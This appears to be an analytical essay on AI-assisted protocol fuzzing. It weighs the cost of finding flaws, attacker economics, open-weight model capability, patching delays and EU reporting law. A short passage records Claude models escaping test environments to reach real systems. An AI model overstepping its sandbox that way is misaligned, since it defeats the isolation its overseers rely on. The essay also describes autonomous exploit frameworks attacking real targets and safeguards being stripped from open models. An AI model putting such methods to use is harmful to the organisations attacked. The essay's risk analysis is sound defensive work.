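More tests help only while the fuzzer is still making progress. The $3,264 run found eight flaws, the same number as the much smaller run. Gondar with GLM-5, an open model, triggered 35 flaws for $392, or about $11 each.

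Failed searches can account for most of an agent's costs. FuzzingBrain V2's successful searches cost an average of $19 when it examined a recent code change and $35 when it examined a whole program. But its four unsuccessful searches accounted for more than half of the $1,785.60 total, which raises the cost to about $50 per flaw found. This is a favorable case because every program in a benchmark contains a flaw. In ordinary code, an agent may spend its whole budget and find nothing, leaving the tester unsure whether the code is safe or the agent missed something.

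## What the automation does to the cost of an attack

An agent run on OpenBSD cost at most $20 on average, and a 5uGue session with Sonnet 4.6 cost about $22. Finding flaws this cheaply may also be making attacks that use them cheaper. To find a new flaw in a protocol implementation, an attacker used to need someone who could read the specification, describe the messages to a fuzzer and interpret the results. The published systems do much of this work at little cost, so people without these skills can now attempt it and skilled attackers can cover more programs.

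The strength of this argument depends on how much of an attack's cost came from the work these systems now do. Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and an attacker who cannot afford to find a new one can often use a flaw that someone else has already published.

### Which stages the published systems cover

An attack through a new protocol flaw has roughly six stages.

| Stage | What the published systems automate | What people still supplied |
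|---|---|---|
| Learning the protocol | Most of it for public standards, part of it for undocumented formats | A program to observe, if there is no public standard |
| Building a test set-up | Very little | Servers, devices, radio equipment and connecting code |
| Finding a failure | Nearly all of it | A new strategy when the agent got stuck |
| Judging whether it is exploitable | Some sorting of false alarms | The final judgment |
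| Exploiting it | Nothing in the fuzzers, some of it in agents that read code | Direction and checking |
| Reaching a target | Nothing | Not part of the research |

For public protocols, the savings in the first stage are modest. Writing the RTSP grammars by hand took eight hours in the ChatAFL study, and producing the reference state machines for ProtocolGPT took over 72. If an expert's hour costs $100, these tasks cost $800 and over $7,200. An organized criminal group could have paid this before language models existed. The change is larger for someone who lacks both the training to do the work and the money to hire an expert.

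Undocumented protocols take longer to work out than documented ones, so automation could save more time on them. But SemPRE only partly recovers unfamiliar formats, and its scores measure accuracy, not how much of an analyst's time it saves.

Most of the papers assume that a test set-up already exists. ProFuzzBench supplies ready-to-run servers, and the $22 for a 5uGue session does not include the equipment or the work of building the system. But a set-up can be reused, so its cost per flaw falls with every flaw the tester finds.

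Hua and colleagues relied on the vendors to confirm which of their crashes were real vulnerabilities and which were already known. An attacker cannot ask the vendor, and would need an expert or a model with good judgment to assess the crashes. As of October 2026, Stenberg still considered AI weak at this kind of assessment.

None of the fuzzers turns a crash into control of a machine. Quarkslab's agents helped with that step for FreeRDP, but a researcher directed them. An attacker who only wants to knock a device offline doesn't need that step, because the failure itself does the harm, as with the Matter and 5G flaws. For these denial-of-service attacks, the published systems cover more of the steps than the table suggests.

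How hard a target is to reach depends mostly on the protocol. Anyone on the internet can send messages to a public mail server. An attacker would need a fake base station within radio range of the phone to exploit the modem flaws, and access to the building's network of devices to exploit the Matter flaws. Language models do little to make either easier to get.

### Was expertise the main barrier?

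Craig Costello, a computer science professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks a lack of expertise was a real barrier for smaller criminal groups. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Costello argues that AI lowers the cost of work that might previously have required these groups to find a specialist. Costello thinks government-backed hackers keep their advantage in long, targeted operations.

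Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) similarly argues that agent frameworks for penetration testing lower the skill an attacker needs and speed up intrusions when misused. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One such framework, ARTEX, appeared as free software in July 2026. Its planning agent divides an objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. According to Cisco Talos, criminals and other intruders were using it within weeks.

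Others expected a much larger effect. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects these statements, which Lambert considers exaggerated. The evidence is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and that Lambert considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. More than a month after its release, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert still largely holds the original view, but is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right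 word for what is coming. Lambert also points out that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in the process.

People who investigate attacks provide the strongest support for the view that finding new flaws was seldom what limited attackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). If known flaws are enough to get in, easier ways of finding new ones do not lower the cost of an attack.

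Suppose an attacker can break into a company with either a new flaw, for $100,000, or a published flaw that the company has not fixed, for $5,000. If automation cuts the price of the new flaw to $20,000, the attacker still uses the published one for $5,000. But a second company installs every fix promptly, so the attacker needs a new flaw, and the price of attacking that company falls from $100,000 to $20,000. On these invented figures, cheaper discovery mainly hurts the organizations with the best defenses.

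Hultquist's observation also describes what attackers do at current prices, and they might act differently if new flaws became as cheap as old ones. For attacks on many victims at once, however, the cost of finding a flaw may never have mattered much. The same two flaws were in all 23 Matter devices, so an attacker could spread the cost of finding one over every home that has such a device.

### A reporter finds a flaw in six hours

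In November 2026, a reporter with no coding experience tested how much expertise was still necessary by using two free models to look for a software flaw (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). In six hours, Otto found one in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of receiving the report, and it now has a CVE. Otto concludes that for many classes of bugs, "the barrier for discovery has disappeared".

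The case is good evidence that a beginner can now find a real flaw in widely used software. It is weaker evidence about network protocols, because a WordPress plugin is web code with public source that runs on an ordinary laptop. Otto did not have to work out a message format, keep a server session in the right state or connect special equipment, so the first two stages took almost no effort or expense.

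Otto also used a model to help choose the target, and avoided software that thousands of researchers already examine, such as Linux. A plugin of this kind is likely to contain more undiscovered flaws than a protocol implementation that others have fuzzed for years. One success also does not show how often beginners fail, because people who spend six hours and find nothing seldom publish an article about it. Otto doubts this flaw will become a major one.

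The security company Forescout reports that its researchers used AI to find four previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Its analysts had missed one of the four in an earlier manual review. In Forescout's new tests, half of the models could produce a working exploit on their own, whereas 93% of the models it tested a year earlier had failed at developing exploits.

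Forescout argues that the best of these models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, put such work within reach of inexperienced attackers, but the testers were professionals who used an agent framework and their own additions to it. Otto's experiment is better evidence about beginners and Forescout's about network software, but neither shows a beginner finding a flaw in a protocol implementation.

### The robot vacuums

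A case from early 2026 comes closer to protocol reverse engineering. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum from the drone maker DJI, with a PlayStation controller, and ended up with access to thousands of other people's vacuums. Several news outlets report these basic facts, but at least three of them rely on The Verge, which had spoken to Azdoufal.

According to Android Authority, Azdoufal used Claude Code to analyze DJI's app and work out how the vacuum communicates with the company's servers. DJI's devices use MQTT, the public protocol on which Huang and colleagues tested ChatFuMe, so the format was not completely unknown. The agent presumably still had to work out how DJI uses MQTT, such as how a device identifies itself and what its commands look like. The result was a remote control for a vacuum that Azdoufal owned.

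Azdoufal could reach other people's vacuums because DJI's servers failed to limit each user to their own device. IAPP's *Thought for the week* explains that the system accepted the credential for one vacuum as valid for roughly 7,000 others, in more than 20 countries. According to TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums*, the servers instead returned credentials for other devices. On either account, Azdoufal did not break any encryption or guess any passwords.

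Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the exposed data included live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps of people's homes. TechSpot's total is higher, at more than 10,000 devices, probably because it includes DJI's power stations, which were also accessible. DJI was still working on fixes when TechRadar published *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo*.

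Once Azdoufal's program could send the servers messages in the right format, the other vacuums responded too, so the agent did not need to find a flaw or write an exploit. Anyone else who had learned the format could have discovered this, so the effort of learning it had probably helped to hide the problem. This supports Costello's side of the argument. Some badly protected systems have been safe mainly because few people made the effort to work out how to communicate with them, and coding agents reduce that effort.

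It is less clear that the agent made a decisive difference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, describes Azdoufal as a software engineer, and he might have managed without an agent, given more time. The reports give no estimate of how much time it saved. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, comments that connected devices are horribly insecure "but we already knew that". A secure server would have refused the other connections, however little effort it took to learn the protocol.

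### What Google has seen attackers do

The cases so far involve researchers, a reporter and a hobbyist. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 16, 2026) describes real attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents.

Its main new case is a system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), the system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch. When it identified the flaw a patch had fixed, it wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval. The server also held data from victims. Google did not disclose how many organizations the operator had successfully attacked, according to Matthews.

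Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first case her group had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to break in. Two months earlier, the previous edition of the tracker had reported no fully autonomous attacks of this kind against real targets.

Google also saw an intruder use a framework called CAIRN against the US aerospace sector. Another attacker used a platform built on PentAGI, a free penetration-testing system, to look for weaknesses in organizations across Asia. Cisco Talos counted more than 700 copies of PentAGI reachable on the internet, though many may belong to legitimate testers.

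In the accounts by Riley, Matthews and Information Age, none of these systems fuzzed or reverse-engineered a network protocol. They worked from published fixes or looked for weaknesses in systems already online. This fits Hultquist's view but is only weak evidence that attackers do not use fuzzing, because news coverage leaves out much of a long report. Attackers would also fuzz a copy of the program on their own machines, so an investigator would see the attack but not how they found the flaw. Google learned about exploit_agent's methods only because of the exposed server.

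Starting from a fix makes an attack cheaper because the patch shows which lines of the program were wrong, so the model has much less to search. Riley reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws. Automation is therefore lowering the cost of both routes in the example of the two companies, and attackers may continue to prefer published flaws even as unknown ones get cheaper to find.

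If protocol fuzzers lead to more fixes, attackers will have more fixes to study, and organizations that install fixes late will be at greater risk. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models began, and it hit hundreds of organizations. Most of the known victims were attacked after the flaws became public.

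The automation also has drawbacks for attackers. Some of the AI-written exploits failed, and agents that run without supervision leave conspicuous traces, so they are easier to detect. Both problems may shrink as models improve.

### How far open-weight models are behind

A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and choose its customers. It loses this control if it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can run a copy privately and remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones is therefore a rough measure of how long limits on hosted models can keep an ability from attackers.

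In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Access | Released | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
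| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | By early autumn 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 had passed the March model but not the April ones, which puts it six to seven months behind in mid-October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests. The table also slightly weakens Lambert's argument, because GLM-5.3 scored just below Mythos Preview on this index.

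The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a shorter delay of four to seven months with an earlier model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on longer attacks against simulated networks. The longer test is more like a real attack, which requires completing several stages in a row. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

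The delay may be getting shorter. AISI had previously measured six to ten months for older open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on an index of general ability on December 3. A model can catch up in general ability without catching up equally in cybersecurity, so this does not replace Epoch's estimate, but the October figure could already be out of date.

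### What the delay means for limits on hosted models

If Epoch's estimate is right, restricting a hosted model gives defenders about half a year in which they can use its abilities and most attackers cannot. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter delay leaves defenders less time to prepare. Half a year is useful for a server whose operator installs fixes in days, but it may be too short for household devices and phone modems, which often get fixes late or never.

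*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an offline experiment by Epoch in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working exploits for six recent versions of Firefox. The model worked from fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that each exploit cost about $1,000 and let a web page read files from a visitor's computer. The model needed no human input, but it did not succeed against Chrome.

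This experiment covers turning a flaw into an attack, the stage that the protocol fuzzers leave out. It started from a published fix, not from a crash found by fuzzing, so it does not show that GLM 5.3 could turn one of 5uGue's crashes into an attack. Lambert points out that an attacker would also still have to get people to visit the page.

Open-weight models may do as well as hosted models at some parts of protocol fuzzing. 5uGue relies heavily on ordinary code and published research, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did about as well in it as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Limits on the strongest hosted models would have had little effect on someone with 5uGue's tools and a phone to test. Such limits matter more for tasks that depend on the model's own ability, such as finding a subtle flaw by reading code.

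Limits on hosted models also work only if the hosting company knows who its customers are. Google found criminals stealing access to paid AI services and reselling it. Some attackers had broken into companies' cloud accounts and run models there. According to Matthews, some victims were charged over $100,000 in a single day. The price of a session hardly matters to these attackers because someone else pays it.

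The operator of exploit_agent connected it to several leading models and to models running locally. Any controls the hosting companies had in place did not keep this operator out, and stricter ones would still have left the local models available.

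## Disclosure, patching and limits on access

Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, but defenders don't benefit from finding it until someone has written a fix and operators have installed it. Whether making flaws easier to find helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends largely on how quickly fixes are written and installed.

The value of patching also depends on how often different searchers find the same flaws. Fixing a flaw that attackers would have found anyway stops them from using it, but fixing a few changes little if a program has so many that searchers rarely find the same ones. The overlap seems considerable. Other people had already reported 44 of 5uGue's 46 unique crashes, although the agent had read published research before it started. Google's Fuzzilli and Big Sleep work very differently, yet their findings overlapped by somewhere between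 25% and 60%.

### What became of the reported flaws

The table shows how many of the new flaws reported in four of the studies had a fix by the time the researchers finished their papers. The numbers have probably risen since.

| System | What it tested | New flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatAFL | Open-source servers | 9 | 3 |
| SemFuzz | Windows components and open-source programs | 5 | 5 |
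| iFinder | Open-source core networks | 84 | 58 |
| FuzzCM | Commercial cellular modules | 21 | 15 |

Meng and colleagues list nine flaws that ChatAFL found. Developers had fixed three of them, two in Live555 and one in the file server ProFTPD, and had confirmed but not yet fixed another four.

Less is known about patching on phones and household devices. mGPTFuzz found two flaws that affected all 23 devices. The developers of the Matter software kit fixed both, but nobody appears to have counted how many Matter or Zigbee devices received an update. Hua and colleagues reported all of 5uGue's new crashes to MediaTek and UNISOC before submitting their paper. They describe working with the vendors on possible patches but report no finished ones.

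### Why a server gets fixed and a modem may not

When the developers of an open-source server publish a fix, a Linux distributor packages it and the server's operator installs it, which can take days. Meanwhile, the operator can often switch off the affected feature or block suspicious traffic. Anyone with the skill, including the person who found the flaw, can also write the fix.

A phone's modem runs closed firmware, so only the chip maker can fix it. Without the source code, Hua and colleagues could give the vendors only general advice, such as checking incoming values more strictly and recovering from errors instead of failing. Once a chip maker has a patch, each phone maker has to build it into an update for each model, and the owner has to install that update. Models that the phone maker no longer supports do not get the patch. Meanwhile, the owner cannot put a firewall between the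 modem and a fake base station.

Household devices often depend on code from several companies. For example, Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The library's developers have fixed it, but a device stays exposed until its manufacturer sends out an update containing the fix. The maker of a cheap smart plug may have no staff for this or no longer exist, and the plug's owner will probably never hear about the flaw.

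These differences make it hard to set one deadline for disclosure. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day period for its most serious findings, starting in January 2027. A short deadline makes sense for a web server because it puts pressure on slow developers and limits how long a flaw stays secret while attackers may already be using it. For a phone modem, however, even 90 days may run out before most owners can get the fix. MediaTek gives phone makers at least two months after they receive a patch before the flaw is published.

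### Publishing the tools

Meng and colleagues released ChatAFL as open code. Hua and colleagues did the same with 5uGue but withheld exploit code and the details of previously unknown crashes. They say they released the rest so that other researchers could reproduce the work and vendors could find crashes sooner. They acknowledge that attackers could use 5uGue too, but argue that operating it and interpreting its output takes expertise. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks "when paired with responsible use".

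The argument about expertise is hard to reconcile with the paper's own system, which it presents as an agent that runs the whole test loop without human help. Withholding details of the crashes also protects less than it would if a person had found them by hand, because anyone with the equipment can run the same tool on the same phones. A condition of responsible use does not bind a stranger who downloads the code.

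There is still a reasonable case for releasing 5uGue. An attacker needs radio equipment and some knowledge of how to use it, and 5Ghoul's programs for attacking 5G phones were already public. Phone makers can also use 5uGue to check which of their models are still exposed to published flaws. Open code also lets other people check results, as the APFuzz paper did by rerunning ChatAFL.

Whether it is sensible to release a fuzzer depends partly on how quickly its targets can be patched. Maintainers and attackers can use a public server fuzzer to find the same flaws, but maintainers who run it first can patch them within days. Flaws found by a modem fuzzer may remain exploitable for years after the vendor learns of them. Researchers who test such devices therefore have more reason to limit or delay what they publish, although the papers rarely discuss this difference.

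Developers can also choose options between full release and secrecy. Anthropic gives the scanning tools it built for Mythos Preview to the security teams of qualifying customers who ask for them. Cisco published a specification that other defenders can use to build a system like its own.

### Access for vetted defenders

Anthropic restricted access to the Mythos Preview model itself. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing, mainly so they could search their own software for flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Each has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access. Anthropic estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

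Safeguards in Anthropic's models normally block some security work, because a request to find a flaw in a server looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or a criminal. Security professionals in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can do research and penetration testing without some of these safeguards. OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, addresses the same problem.

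Protocol fuzzing is an awkward case for such safeguards because the work consists of writing malformed messages and trying to crash systems with them. A bank's security team can prove who it is and why it needs access, but this is probably harder for a student testing secondhand phones or a volunteer who maintains a small server. Anthropic's updates do not include the number of legitimate testers its safeguards turn away.

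By June, Anthropic had approved about 200 organizations to use Mythos Preview, but it expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the strongest cybersecurity tools. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that in October the company merged Glasswing and the verification program into a single scheme with three levels of access. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a stronger successor released in November.

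Defenders who rely on a hosted model can also lose it without warning. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which did not return until July.

Vetting customers does not prevent accidents. Anthropic's *Security* page lists an investigation from July 2026 into three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. An agent that looks for flaws needs a properly isolated test network, even if its user is trustworthy.

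The early results from Glasswing's partners are impressive but hard to check. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before.

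Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing details, and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic says it is withholding details because publishing them before the flaws are patched would put users at risk. This was a good reason in May, when most of the findings were a few weeks old, but it weakens as the disclosure periods run out, unless the flaws are still unpatched.

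### Fixing lags behind finding

In 2025, maintainers complained mostly about worthless reports. In July, curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the security reports the project had received since January were AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

Vulnerability reports improved in 2026, but their volume has overwhelmed some maintainers. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

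The number of these flaws that have a fix is hard to determine. Anthropic gave a figure in May for serious flaws only, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave a broader one for the same date. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, later made two counts from Anthropic's public ledger of findings, the first in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the second in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). EconoTimes published newer figures from Anthropic three weeks after that.

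| Date in 2026 | Source | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Anthropic (serious flaws sent to maintainers) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| May 22 | Cloud Security Alliance (flaws sent to maintainers) | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September | Garrity (flaws in the ledger) | 2,736 | 202 | 7% |
| November 9 | VulnCheck (flaws made public) | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |
| November 30 | EconoTimes (Anthropic's figures) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

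The last two rows can't come from the same records, because the later count has fewer flaws but almost three times as many fixes. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes and its ledger only 202. The ledger is probably incomplete, which would make VulnCheck's count of 217 too low. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings. This makes the fix rate look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But even by Anthropic's figures, only about one flaw in eight had a confirmed fix after almost eight months.

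In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Many reports were still within the 90-day period, some developers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix them were already overloaded. The first explanation no longer applies to reports from the spring. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. This average excludes flaws that are still unpatched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

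Companies that scan their own code do much better at patching. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos Preview. These companies have paid staff and don't need an outside volunteer to accept the report. The main shortage therefore seems to be of people with the time and authority to change the code. This shortage is worst in open-source projects, which supply many of the servers that protocol fuzzers test.

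Accurate reports can still waste maintainers' time. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer with 50 reports therefore cannot rely on the model's ratings to decide which to fix first. By November, the curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities. Even if it also rejects some of the other 15, the acceptance rate would still be far higher than the 5% of 2025.

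Delays add to the work. In 18 cases, developers had already patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and by November Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates. Some duplicates may be repeats within its own list, but the 18 cases are clear evidence that other people find the same flaws before Anthropic reports them. Some of those people could be attackers, although there is little sign of this so far. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs it had linked to Anthropic.

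Anthropic has started to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. Protocol fuzzing researchers could similarly help by including a reproducible test and a proposed fix in their reports, which would leave maintainers with much less to do than if they received only a crash.

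### What EU law requires of manufacturers

Until recently, the maker of a connected device could often keep quiet about attacks on it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act changes this for hardware and software that connect to a network, including phones and smart-home devices. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026).

The duties cover severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers are already using. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

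| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the full notification |

Manufacturers report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national incident response team, which passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional cases the team may delay passing it on. Caution makes sense because a report may describe an unpatched flaw, and a leak would tell more attackers about it.

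The most important limit for the flaws in this field is that reports are required only for actively exploited vulnerabilities. Crashing a phone in a laboratory does not show that any attacker is doing the same, so neither the 5uGue crashes nor the Matter bugs would trigger a report by themselves. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of other vulnerabilities later. Until then, researchers depend on the vendor's goodwill and the threat of publication.

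The reporting duties also do not guarantee a fix. The 14-day deadline starts only when a corrective measure exists, so if the manufacturer never produces one, the final report is never due. The Act's broader requirements, including secure design and continued patching, apply from December 2027. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), products that reach the market before then are exempt from the design rules, but the reporting duties apply to them as long as they are still on sale. Many of the plugs, bulbs and phones now in use will therefore never have to meet the design rules.

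If attackers exploit a flaw in a third-party component, every manufacturer whose product it affects has to report it. If exploited, a flaw like the two in the Matter kit could therefore lead to many reports, one from each affected device maker. The platform cannot yet receive reports automatically, so someone at each company would have to fill in a web form.

*Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from the German industry association Bitkom, reported the day before the duties began that only three in ten companies had prepared for the Act. On December 1, heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported on the German government's first review, which found that the reporting process was working but that there were still gaps in testing bodies and capacity.

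Stewards, the Act's term for organizations that support open-source projects, get more time. Their reporting duty begins on December 11, 2027, Markovic reports. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), it will apply to them only as far as they are involved in developing a product. Stewards that are involved will have to meet the 24-hour deadline while their maintainers already struggle to handle the reports they receive.
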